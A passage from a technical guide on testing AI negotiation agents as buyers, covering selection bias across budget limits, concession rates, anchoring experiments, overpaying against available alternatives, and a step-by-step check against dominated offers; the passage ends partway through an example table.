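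If the average covers only completed deals, selection could account for the entire gap. On an item like the Camry, deals within budget would produce a larger gap than the reported one unless high-budget buyers got discounts of more than 27%. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides in one of the paper's comparisons, the average discount was only 6.11%. So an average over completed deals would probably have to include many of the over-budget deals to show a nine-point gap.

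If the average also includes failed negotiations, it leaves out no deals, but it counts some prices that nobody paid. If a buyer with a low budget keeps refusing while the seller lowers the price, the last offer before the talks fail counts as a discount. The gap between high and low budgets would still be evidence of early settlement, since buyers with more money accepted before the seller had come down as far, but it would overstate what buyers with low budgets saved.

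The published formulas therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from weaker bargaining. Comparing only the retail and high budgets is better, because both allow every price up to retail. If discounts are smaller at the high budget, selection can explain the difference only through deals above retail, which a tester can count separately. The code and data are public, so others could check this.

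For a new test, the simplest approach is to set all the limits above the seller's opening price. This won't detect an agent that accepts the first price within its limit, because that agent pays the opening price whatever the limit is. Detecting it requires limits below the opening price, and the tester then has to report the share of negotiations that end in a deal alongside each average price.

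Comparing the same items across limits is not enough to remove the bias, because prices can also vary between runs on a single item. If the $70, $80 and $90 prices in the example came from different runs on one item, the $75 limit would still keep only the $70 runs.

A more cautious method is to trim the higher-limit results. With the $75 limit, one third of the negotiations end in a deal, so the tester keeps the cheapest third of the deals at the $100 limit and compares the two averages. Both are $70, so there is no evidence of pass-through. If the trimmed average at the higher limit were $74, the $4 difference would be hard to explain by the deals that the lower limit prevented. The method assumes that any negotiation that succeeds under the lower limit would also have succeeded under the higher one. It tends to understate the pass-through, because the lower limit may not have removed exactly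 the most expensive deals.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the five-budget comparison with 2026 models. The newest models in the original study are from 2025, so its nine-point gap is a reason to test a current agent, whose gap may differ.

Luca and colleagues come closest in design. They reused the setup of Zhu and colleagues with 350 products, but kept only the highest and lowest budgets and pooled the results from both. The lowest budget is below the seller's cost, so comparing prices between the two budgets would have relied on low-budget deals that should never have happened. Their models were also no newer, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Depending on the model, 0.35% to 1.80% of negotiations ended in over-budget deals.

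Other experiments changed how much the item was worth to the buyer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* doubled the buyer's resale price from 60 to 120, while the seller's cost stayed at 30. The buyer's share of the surplus stayed fairly stable for the flagship OpenAI model and rose for two smaller ones. The price paid can rise even when the buyer's share does, because the surplus grew from 30 to 90. If the buyer's share goes from 39.9% to 52.7%, as in the result mentioned earlier, the price paid rises from about 48 to about 73, or 41 cents for each extra dollar of resale value. This increase isn't necessarily a mistake, because the buyers had more to gain from a deal.

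Bergemann and colleagues sorted their negotiations into five groups by the buyer's reservation price. As a buyer, o3 kept between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 42% and 48%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17% in the lowest group to 30% in the highest. A steady share of about half suggests that o3 would pay roughly 50 cents more for each dollar added to its reservation price if the seller's cost stayed the same. But the groups contained different items, so the sellers' costs changed too.

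*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in the first version of its benchmark. All three closed every deal and scored lower as buyers than as sellers. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 58.5 as a buyer and 81.1 as a seller. This shows that newer models can still buy poorly, but the benchmark did not vary the limit for the same item, so we can't tell from the scores whether a higher limit was the cause.

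### Finding the pattern in deployment logs

A reviewer may be able to find the same problem in the logs of an agent already in use, without a separate experiment. The simplest sign is a cluster of prices just below the limit. To look for one, the reviewer divides each purchase price by its limit and plots how many purchases fall in each band of two percentage points. Suppose that out of 1,000 purchases, each band from 80% to 98% of the limit contains about 40, and the last band, from 98% to 100%, contains 230. That is about 190 more than expected from the bands just below it.

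Prices can cluster near the limit for innocent reasons. A user who sets the limit from a shop's quote will often pay close to that limit. Limits and prices also tend to fall near the same round numbers, such as a limit of $100 and a price of $99.99. And if the software replaces a forbidden price with the limit, as one version of the controls tested by Shi and colleagues did, prices will cluster at exactly the limit.

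To tell whether the market or the limit is setting the price, the reviewer should compare what several users with different limits paid for the same item at about the same time. If a pair of headphones sells for around $85 to users with limits of $90, $100 and $120, the price comes from the market. If those users pay about $88, $98 and $117, the price is following the limit.

The offer history shows how the agent reached the price it paid. An agent that settles early will usually accept the first offer below its limit, so the reviewer can count how often this happens and how many rounds were left. The reviewer can also search the messages for cases where the agent stated its limit before the seller's final offer. Both checks require logs of every offer and message, not only the final payment.

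A higher limit can raise the price paid even when prices don't cluster near the limit. The agent in the first example paid an average of $100 with a $150 limit, yet it paid 30 cents more for every dollar added to the limit. To detect this effect, the reviewer has to compare prices for the same item under different limits, for instance by regressing price on limit with a separate baseline for each item.

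Even then, the users chose their own limits, and their reasons may also affect the price. Someone who needs an item today may set a higher limit and leave the agent less time to bargain. The logs should record how urgent each purchase was. They should also include failed negotiations and blocked offers, because a log of only completed purchases has the same selection problem as the experiments.

A small randomized trial avoids the problem that users choose their own limits. With the users' consent, the software could lower the limit by 10% on a random half of purchases. If the median purchase has a $100 limit and the price falls by 30 cents for each dollar cut from the limit, the change would save about $3 on a typical deal. The operator would have to weigh that saving against any deals that fail because of the lower limit.

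## How to test concession speed and the pull of the opening price

Even if a higher limit doesn't raise the price an agent pays, the agent may still pay too much because it raises its bids too quickly or bids higher when the seller's opening price is high. A tester can measure both problems from the record of offers.

### How to calculate a concession rate

A buyer's concession rate is the fraction of the remaining distance to its limit that it gives up from one bid to the next:

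- buyer's concession rate = (next bid − current bid)/(limit − current bid)

Bergemann and colleagues use the buyer's reservation price in this formula instead of the limit. In the running example, both are $100. For a seller, the rate is the drop in the asking price divided by the difference between the current asking price and the seller's reservation price.

The table starts from a $50 bid and applies two rates to a $100 limit. They are the average rates of the quickest and slowest buyers in a tournament described below.

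| | Rate of 0.67 | Rate of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bid | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Second bid | $83.50 | $73.50 |
| Third bid | $94.56 | $85.96 |
| Fourth bid | $98.20 | $92.56 |

The constant rates are only illustrative, because real agents concede faster at some points than at others. But at a rate of 0.67, the buyer quickly loses room to bargain, with $16.50 left to concede after one step and $1.80 after three.

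Suppose a seller with a cost of $60 opens at $130 and halves the distance to its cost each round, asking $130, $95 and then $77.50. Each side accepts an offer that is at least as good as the one it was about to make. The quick buyer bids $50 and then $83.50, and the seller accepts because it was about to ask for only $77.50. The slow buyer bids $50 and then $73.50, the seller comes down to $77.50, and the buyer accepts. The quick buyer pays $6 more than the slow buyer.

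The same bids give different rates under different limits. A move from $50 to $83.50 is a rate of 0.67 with a $100 limit but 0.335 with a $150 limit, so an agent with a higher limit would seem to concede more slowly. If the limit varies between runs, the tester should replace it with the item's worth in the formula for every run and count any bids above that worth separately.

### The tournament of five models

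Bergemann and colleagues tested o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash in all 25 buyer-seller pairings, including each model against itself. Each pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, which accounts for the 15,000 negotiations mentioned earlier. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 400 of the listings. The seller posted a price first, and the negotiation could last up to ten rounds. Both sides could look up the item's historical high and low prices. Every model received the same prompt, which advised it to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions.

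These are the results for the five buyers where a deal was possible:

| Buyer | Surplus kept | Deals closed | Concession rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 0.47 | 6.50 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 0.51 | 7.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 94.4% | 0.52 | 6.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 0.53 | 6.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 0.67 | 5.72 |

The five models' violation rates are all under 1% here and barely differ. On the $40 surplus in the running example, however, o3's share would be worth $18.88 (a price of $81.12) and Gemini-2.5-Flash's $9.72 (a price of $90.28). The surplus column covers only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, o3 kept 46.3% of the surplus and Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 21.0%.

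The choice of seller mattered even more than the choice of buyer. Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 36.5% of the surplus when it bought from DeepSeek-V3 but only 11.6% when it bought from o3. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its reservation price on average, while the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. It then conceded faster than the other four, at a rate of 0.55 per round, but still kept the most surplus (77.0%) and closed the most deals (95.6%).

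A seller that opens high can concede quickly and still ask a high price. If the cost were $60, o3 would open at $182.40 on average, and one concession at its rate of 0.55 would bring the price down to $115.08. The buyer would see a $67 cut, but the new price would be only slightly below the other sellers' opening prices. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which concedes the slowest at 0.43, would open at $123.60. After two concessions at these rates, o3 would be asking $84.79 and Gemini-2.5-Pro $80.66. A seller's concession rate therefore means little without its opening price. Ranking the five sellers by concession rate gives a different order from ranking them by surplus.

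Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as price discrimination. The seller starts far above cost and lowers its price until the buyer stops resisting, so buyers who resist less pay more. In the tournament, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus against Gemini-2.5-Flash and 67.7% against a copy of itself. With a cost of $60 and a surplus of $40, those shares correspond to prices of $95.36 and $87.08.

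As a buyer, o3 also pushed some sellers below their own limits. In the 200 listings where no deal made sense, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Flash did so 9.5% of the time, and o3 never did.

### Why the quickest buyer closed the fewest deals

Gemini-2.5-Flash gave way quickly as a buyer and got worse prices and fewer deals, although quick concessions might be expected to produce more deals. Bergemann and colleagues say that its cautious approach was associated with more walkaways. They argue that a buyer who concedes quickly reveals how much it is willing to pay.

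One possible explanation for the walkaways is that a quick buyer soon has little left to offer. At a rate of 0.67, the buyer in the first table reaches $98.20 by its fourth bid. If the seller is still asking $105, the buyer can add only $1.80 and may conclude that no deal is possible. The seller may think it worth waiting, because the buyer has just raised its bid by $33.50 and then by $11.06. A slower buyer would still have $7.44 to offer in exchange for further price cuts.

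The results for individual sellers fit this explanation. Gemini-2.5-Flash closed the fewest deals with the sellers that conceded most slowly:

| Seller | Seller's concession rate | Deals closed by Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.43 | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 85.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 89.0% |
| o3 | 0.55 | 91.5% |

Each seller's rate here is an average over all five buyers, and five sellers are too few to settle the question. Gemini-2.5-Flash's opening bids don't seem to explain its results as a buyer. Its first bid averaged 37% below the seller's asking price, in the middle of the 34% to 40% range for the five buyers, although Bergemann and colleagues describe its opening bids as unaggressive.

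### What the tournament can't prove

Among the five buyers, the faster a model conceded, the less surplus it earned, but this doesn't show that conceding more slowly would have earned any of them more. Each buyer took part in 2,000 negotiations where a deal was possible, so the averages are fairly precise. But there are only five models, and they differ in many ways besides their pace. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3 conceded at almost the same rate, 0.51 and 0.52, yet their surplus shares were about ten points apart.

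The concession rate and the surplus share are also related partly by arithmetic, because both come from the same series of bids. If two buyers start at $50 and reach a deal in the same number of rounds, the one that ends at $95 must have conceded faster than the one that ends at $80, even if pace had no effect on the seller. Bergemann and colleagues also calculated concession rates only for valid deals. Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate of 0.67 therefore excludes the 13.6% of negotiations it failed to close, and can't directly explain why they failed.

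Better evidence comes from changing how a model bids without changing the model itself. The training experiments by Bergemann and colleagues changed other parts of a model's behavior as well as its pace. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) came closer with AgoraBench, a benchmark that covers nine kinds of market and nine products. In one comparison, language-model buyers either chose their own bids or followed a fixed schedule that rose in a straight line from 50% to 100% of the budget.

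The fixed schedule led to far fewer deals. Six newer buyer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, closed 96.4% of single-item negotiations when they chose their own bids and 36.2% when they followed the schedule. The seller in these tests was DeepSeek-v3.2, which tended to leave early. Against a more patient seller, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the schedule dragged negotiations out until they stalled.

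The schedule was still better overall for two of the six buyers. Oh and colleagues score each negotiation on the buyer's surplus share, the reduction from the opening price and how well the product matches what the buyer wanted. A failed negotiation scores zero. With the schedule, Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.46 to 1.86, although it reached a deal in only 67.1% of its negotiations, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 1.87 to 2.12. The schedule also prevents the buyer from reacting to the seller, so the test can't isolate the effect of speed. But the results give good reason not to assume that slower bidding always brings more deals or better results.

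### Measuring an agent's pace with a scripted seller

If the seller is a language model, its concessions depend partly on the buyer's, so the tester can't tell whose pace they are measuring. A scripted seller avoids this problem because it gives the same series of asking prices, with the same messages, in every run, whatever the buyer bids.

The tester should run at least two scripts. In one, the seller comes down steadily, say from $130 to $85 in steps of $5. In the other, the seller repeats $130 and gives no reason. An agent that raises its bids at the same pace in both is bidding against itself in the second, because the seller has offered nothing in return. If the agent slows down in the second script, it is responding to the seller's concessions. The average concession rate alone wouldn't reveal this difference.

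An acceptance should count as the last bid. Suppose an agent with a $100 limit bids $50, $55 and $60, then accepts an asking price of $95. Its first two concession rates are low, at 0.10 and 0.11, but by accepting it concedes $35 of the remaining $40, a rate of 0.875. A tester who counts only the bids would miss the largest concession.

Some agents also lower their bids during a negotiation. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that went from $480 to $475 and then $450 before returning to $480 and agreeing to a deal. A drop from $80 to $75 with a $100 limit gives a rate of −0.25. Averaging such a drop with the later increase can make an inconsistent agent look slow, so the tester should report how often bids fall as well as the average rate.

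Near the limit, small concessions produce high rates. With a $100 limit, raising an offer from $98 to $99 is a rate of 0.50 but costs only a dollar. The first two or three concessions are usually more informative because they involve more money. It also helps to report the dollar value of each concession and to include negotiations that ended without a deal.

### The anchoring test

Anchoring is the pull of an opening price on later offers and on the final price. The idea comes from research on people. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) showed in *First Offers as Anchors* that an opening offer shifts the other side's reference point and predicts the final price. A test of an AI buyer measures how much a seller can gain just by opening with a higher price.

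To test this, the tester runs the same agent on the same item with the same limit and changes only the seller's opening price. For the running example, the three opening prices could be $110, $130 and $150. All three are above the $100 limit, so the agent can't simply accept the first price. The results might look like this:

| Opening price | Agent's first bid | Average final price | Buyer keeps |
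|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $58 | $79 | $21 |
| $130 | $64 | $82 | $18 |
| $150 | $70 | $85 | $15 |

The strength of the pull is the change in the final price divided by the change in the opening price. Here it is $6/$40, or 0.15, so each extra dollar in the opening price costs the buyer 15 cents. The same calculation for the first bid gives $12/$40, or 0.30.

The seller's later asking prices must be the same in all three conditions. Otherwise the final price can rise even if the buyer ignores the opening price. The slow buyer from the earlier example always bids $50, $73.50 and $85.96. When it faces the seller that halves the distance to its cost of $60 each round, an opening price of $110 leads to a deal at $73.50, $130 leads to $77.50, and $150 leads to $82.50. This looks like a pull of 0.225, but the final price rose only because the higher opening prices also raised the seller's later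 asking prices.

If the seller instead asks $95 and then $77.50 after every opening price, this buyer pays $77.50 in all three conditions, and the pull is zero. The fixed series has its own drawback, because a drop from $150 to $95 is a bigger concession than a drop from $110 to $95, and an agent may reward the bigger concession. The agent makes its first bid after seeing only the opening price, so that bid avoids both problems. The tester should therefore report both the first bid and the final price.

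The version where all the seller's asking prices rise together is also worth running, because real sellers often bargain that way. It measures the total cost of facing a seller who opens high, while the version with fixed later prices shows how much of that cost comes from the agent's own response to the high opening.

The effect may be small, so the test needs many runs. If final prices on an item have a standard deviation of $10, 20 negotiations at each opening price give a 95% margin of error of about ±$6.20 for the difference between the highest and lowest openings, slightly more than the $6 difference in the table. With 100 negotiations at each opening price, the margin is about ±$2.80. A very high opening price may also end some negotiations early, so the tester should report the share of deals closed and the average surplus, counting failed negotiations as zero.

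### What published tests of anchoring found

A small experiment in AgoraBench is the closest to this test. Oh and colleagues had a seller open at either $550 or $520 for a camera and recorded the average price for three older Gemini buyers. They also tried letting the buyer name the first price.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer bids first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
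| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the seller's opening price by $30 raised the final price by $12.50, $14.80 and $5.40 for the three buyers, a pull of 0.42, 0.49 and 0.18. Bidding first helped two of the buyers but not Gemini 1.5 Flash, which paid more when it bid first than when the seller opened at $550. Its weak first bid may have given the seller a favorable anchor, but the experiment didn't test this.

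These estimates are uncertain because each average comes from at most ten negotiations, and the paper gives no margins of error. If prices had a standard deviation of $20, the margin of error for the difference between two averages of ten would be about ±$17.50, more than any of the three increases. The average price rose for all three buyers, which mildly supports anchoring, but the sizes of the increases could easily be wrong. The benchmark includes newer models only in its other experiments.

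Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a much larger test. They took 161 items from a dataset of Craigslist listings and ran two negotiations per item in each condition, or 322 per condition. Each agent had a target price but no price limit. In the baseline condition, neither agent received instructions about anchoring. In the anchoring condition, the researchers prompted the seller to start above its target price but didn't specify how far above. In another condition, they also warned the buyer in the prompt that the seller was using this tactic.

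All four models that negotiated against copies of themselves paid significantly more when the seller used anchoring. Takenami and colleagues report the effect in utility points, each equal to 70% of the gap between the buyer's target price and the seller's. The table converts their results into percentages of that gap and includes two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they reply.

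| Buyer | Seller | Extra price paid under anchoring | Extra price paid with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 38% of the gap | 29% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 44% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ | Qwen2.5 | 18% | 0% |

For one apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530, a gap of $1,020. At the average rates, anchoring would cost about $270 with GPT-4o and $450 with Llama 3. In one pair of negotiations over this apartment, the seller opened at $2,550 without the anchoring instruction and settled at $2,150. With the instruction, it opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450.

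In that example, the opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300. The instruction may therefore have changed more than the opening price, for instance by making the seller hold out longer. The study compares two ways of selling, one of which starts with a high price, so it can't isolate the effect of the opening price as the test above does. The adversarial counterparts in TERMS-Bench have the same drawback.

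To score the results, Takenami and colleagues also calculated a maximum acceptable price for each buyer, but they didn't tell the buyers what it was. For the apartment, it would be $2,244. In the anchoring condition, all four models that negotiated against copies of themselves paid more than this maximum on average. A hard limit at that price would have blocked the $2,450 deal, but not a deal at $2,240, which is $90 more than the buyer paid without anchoring.

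After each negotiation, the agents answered a 16-question satisfaction survey. The researchers read 50 pairs of negotiations between GPT-4o agents in which the buyer paid more under anchoring. In 32 of them, the buyer was more satisfied with the anchored deal. The researchers suggest that bringing the seller down from a high opening price looks like a success to the buyer. A builder therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's own assessment of whether it got a good deal.

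Each agent in the study also had randomly chosen personality traits, such as being agreeable or anxious. None of the traits was significantly related to how strongly anchoring affected the buyer, though personality may still affect the price in other ways.

### Whether reasoning or a warning reduces the effect

The warning reduced the effect in every pairing, but usually didn't remove it. The extra price fell only from 27% to 22% of the gap for GPT-4o, but by about half for Qwen2.5. A warning therefore seems worth including, though a builder can't assume it will be enough.

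Reasoning alone gave mixed results. QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning. Without a warning, QwQ's extra price was 18% of the gap, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5, a statistically significant difference, but o1 did no better than GPT-4o. Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, which their results support for QwQ but only partly for o1.

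Reasoning and a warning together worked best, cutting o1's extra price to 14% of the gap and QwQ's to zero. The warning may have given these models something specific to reason about. In another negotiation over the apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and the buyer's prompt included a warning. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing toward its target and settled at $1,950. o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of the 50 cases where the seller made both models the same opening offer.

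One buyer can also pay less than another without being less affected by anchoring. In the baseline condition, o1 did better than GPT-4o by the equivalent of about $180 on the apartment. Anchoring without a warning raised the price by a similar amount for both models, so o1 still did better by about $160. A builder choosing between models should therefore compare both the prices they pay and how far anchoring moves those prices.

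These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the oldest have long been superseded, so a builder can't use the results to predict how strongly a current model will respond to a high opening price. The results do suggest comparing the same agent with and without a warning and, where possible, with different amounts of reasoning.

### When an opening price is real information

A buyer can reasonably respond to the opening price. Sellers with higher costs often ask for more, so a high opening price can be evidence that a low final price isn't possible. A buyer that ignored the opening price completely might make hopeless bids and lose worthwhile deals.

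In the tournament, four of the five models opened at about twice their reservation price. A buyer that knew it was facing one of these four could reasonably infer from an opening price of $130 that the seller's cost was around $65. But o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, so the same $130 would suggest a cost of about $43. A buyer that mistook o3 for one of the other sellers would overestimate the cost by about $22. These are only averages, but they show that a buyer can learn from an opening price only if it knows how the seller tends to set one.

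The tester can also use this to calculate how strong a reasonable response would be. Suppose sellers always open at twice their cost, and the two sides split the surplus evenly. Each extra dollar in the opening price then means 50 cents more in cost and 25 cents more in the final price, so a pull of 0.25 would be justified and a pull of 0.40 would be too strong. If the opening price has nothing to do with cost, and the buyer knows this, the justified pull is zero.

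A test can separate anchoring from an attempt to estimate the seller's cost by making the opening price unrelated to that cost. The tester fixes the cost at $60, draws the opening price at random from $110, $130 and $150, and tells the agent that the price was drawn at random. If the agent still pays more after a high opening, it isn't learning anything about the cost. The tester can also tell the agent that the cost is $60. If the pull then disappears, the agent was probably using the opening price to estimate the cost. If the pull remains, anchoring is the more likely explanation, although the agent may also read a high opening as a sign of a tough seller.

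It helps to run a matching set of negotiations in which the opening price depends on the seller's cost. The cost varies from $50 to $70, the opening price is always twice the cost, and the agent learns from its prompt that the two are linked. A good agent should respond to the opening price in this set and ignore it in the set where opening prices are random. An agent that responds equally in both isn't using the information about how the seller set the price. An agent that ignores the price in both may do well against a manipulative seller but lose deals with honest sellers whose costs are high.

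None of the published experiments did this. In AgoraBench, the camera was the same at both opening prices, but the buyer couldn't know that the opening price was unrelated to the seller's cost. Takenami and colleagues came closest, in a condition where they warned the buyer that the seller was using anchoring. The warning gave the buyer a reason to trust the opening price less, but most models still paid more than in the baseline. However, the researchers didn't tell the buyer how much the seller had inflated the price, and the higher payments could also have come from the seller bargaining harder throughout.

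The principal loses the same amount whether the agent was biased or drew a reasonable conclusion from a misleading price. A seller that knows buyers treat the opening price as evidence of cost can exploit this by opening higher. But the builder needs to know the cause to decide what to change. If telling the agent the seller's cost removes the pull of the opening price, better information about costs or market prices should help. If the pull remains, more information about the item is unlikely to.

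## How to catch offers that are worse than an available alternative

An agent that concedes slowly and ignores high opening prices can still pay $92 for an item that another seller is offering for $85. The $92 offer is a dominated offer, meaning it is worse for the principal than another offer open at the same time, and better in no respect. Software that records both prices as they arrive can catch this mistake before the agent pays.

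### Four forms that pass a price limit

In each of these examples, the buyer's agent has a hard limit of $100.

| Form | Best alternative open | What the agent does | Limit check | Avoidable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid above the seller's asking price | The seller is asking $70 | Bids $75 | passes | $5 |
| Acceptance above a public list price | Anyone can buy the item for $85 | Accepts $95 | passes | $10 |
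| Acceptance of the worse of two offers | Another seller offers the same item for $85 | Accepts $92 | passes | $7 |
| Acceptance of a package worse on every issue | $90, delivery in 3 days, two-year warranty | Accepts $95, delivery in 7 days, one-year warranty | passes | $5, 4 days and a year of warranty |

The $75 bid is a mistake even before the seller replies, because the seller can accept it, and the principal would then pay $5 more than if the agent had agreed to the asking price.

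A public list price counts as an open offer only if the principal could buy at that price now. Some of the buyers tested by Zhu and colleagues paid more than the retail price even though they knew it. A budget check can't prevent this when the budget is above the list price. In one negotiation from the multi-buyer experiments by Liu and colleagues, the buyer had a budget of $38.37 for a product listed at $34.99. It aimed to pay less than the list price, but a budget check would have allowed it to pay up to $3.38 above that price.

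A package is dominated if it is worse than the alternative on at least one issue and better on none, even if it matches the alternative on all the others.

### Bids above the seller's asking price

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this mistake. It used a test platform called NegotiationArena, in which a seller names a price and a buyer responds. The seller's cost was between 20 and 40 units of a made-up currency. Default buyers valued the item at 60 to 80, while "over-valued" buyers were willing to pay about ten times the seller's cost. The over-valued buyers should have accepted the seller's first price or bid below it, but they bid above it in 41% of 100 trials, compared with 11% for default buyers.

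This experiment used only a November 2023 version of GPT-4, though other parts of the study included GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 treated meeting the seller in the middle as required. In the study's ordinary negotiations, each new price tended to be close to the average of the last two. A buyer that splits the difference between its limit and a $70 asking price bids $85 if its limit is $100 and $535 if its limit is $1,000.

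The fourfold difference may partly reflect how often buyers could overbid without exceeding their own valuations. If a seller opens at 90, a buyer who values the item at 300 can bid above that and stay within its valuation, but a buyer who values it at 70 can't. The two rates don't separate trials where this was possible from trials where it wasn't. They also count bids, so they don't show how much money the mistake cost.

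No later study seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so the 41% is weak evidence about current agents. Some later benchmarks are also poor tests for the mistake. In AgoraBench, for example, Oh and colleagues always set the seller's first price above the buyer's limit, so a hard limit would block any first bid above the seller's price.

A builder can repeat the test with 200 negotiations, 100 with a $100 limit and 100 with a $1,000 limit. The seller always opens at $70, and the item is worth $100. The builder counts the agent's first bids above $70. If these bids are more common with the higher limit, the agent is probably using the limit to choose its bid. If no bids exceed $70 in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

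### Taking the first proposal without comparing

When several sellers compete, an agent can also lose money by not comparing their offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this at Microsoft, using a simulated market where language-model agents bought meals or contractors' services for customers. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extra features, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent was instructed to find the cheapest business that met every requirement.

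Agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1, which chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of responding first as 10- to 30-fold, but in this case it was 4.5-fold.

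The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. When the results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The models' bias toward early proposals may therefore come from acting before other proposals arrive, rather than from an inability to read a list.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100 in the larger restaurant market, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to talk to more unsuitable businesses and accept their early proposals.

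These results are good evidence that the agents often didn't compare proposals, but they don't measure how much the agents overpaid. Taking the first of several identical proposals costs the customer nothing extra. When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Each customer valued a suitable purchase at twice its average price, so finding a suitable business mattered much more than finding the cheapest one.

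To measure how much an agent overpays, a tester can have three sellers offer the same item at $85, $90 and $95, in random order. An agent that ignores price will pay $90 on average, $5 more than necessary. The tester should run one version where all three offers arrive together and another where they arrive a minute apart. If the agent overpays only in the second, it can compare offers but doesn't wait for them.

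If an agent accepts $95 before the other offers arrive, it hasn't accepted a dominated offer, because nothing better was open yet. Software that checks only for dominated offers would therefore miss the loss. To catch it, the agent has to seek rival quotes before it buys.

### What Davidson and colleagues did and didn't find

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) neither counts dominated offers nor finds that models frequently accept them. But a later paper by Bergemann and colleagues cites it as finding that models "frequently accept dominated offers", which makes the problem sound better documented than it is.

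Davidson and colleagues had language models negotiate rental agreements as landlord and tenant. The two sides had opposing interests on some issues, such as rent. On others, they wanted the same thing but didn't know that the other side did too. For example, both might score 0 for a six-month lease and 10 for a three-year lease. Three years is then best for both, but they have to discover that they agree.

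When two copies of the same model negotiated over a single issue of this kind and reached a deal, GPT-4 averaged 0.99 of the maximum score. Claude 2 averaged 0.61, and GPT-3.5 and Cohere's Command model each averaged 0.78. Davidson and colleagues write that these three "converge to mediocre agreements". On the lease scale, 0.61 corresponds to about two years, a year less than both sides wanted.

A two-year lease is worse for both sides than a three-year lease, but it is a dominated offer only if a three-year offer was still open. The scores show that a better deal was possible, but not whether anyone had proposed it. The models may have accepted dominated offers in some negotiations, but the published results can't show how often.

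Software that compares open offers can't find a package nobody has proposed, and newer evidence suggests agents have trouble finding such packages themselves. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Salesforce researchers found that agents worked out what the other side valued but often failed to use this to gain on the issues that mattered most to their own side. Requiring an agent to state what it wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic but did not make the final agreements more efficient.

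### The check, step by step

A dominance check compares each deal the model is about to make with the other open offers. It runs in ordinary code, alongside the price limit:

1. Log every binding offer when it arrives. Record the seller, the item, the full price with fees and delivery, the expiry time and any other terms that matter to the principal. Log public list prices in the same way if the item is in stock.
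2. When the model tries to accept an offer or make a bid, hold the action and ignore all offers that have expired or that the seller has withdrawn.
3. Compare the proposed deal with every remaining offer for the item, including the same seller's current asking price.
4. If another offer is at least as good on price and every other term, and better on at least one, block the action and show the model the better offer.
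5. If another offer is cheaper but the code can't tell whether its other terms are as good, ask the principal.
6. Otherwise, pass the action on to the limit check.

The log is easiest to build if the model makes and accepts offers through separate tool calls, as in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator.

Suppose the log contains three offers for a pair of headphones:

| Seller | Price | Condition | Delivery | Open until |
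|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $92 | new | 3 days | 3:00 |
| B | $85 | new | 3 days | 2:00 |
| C | $70 | refurbished | 3 days | 5:00 |

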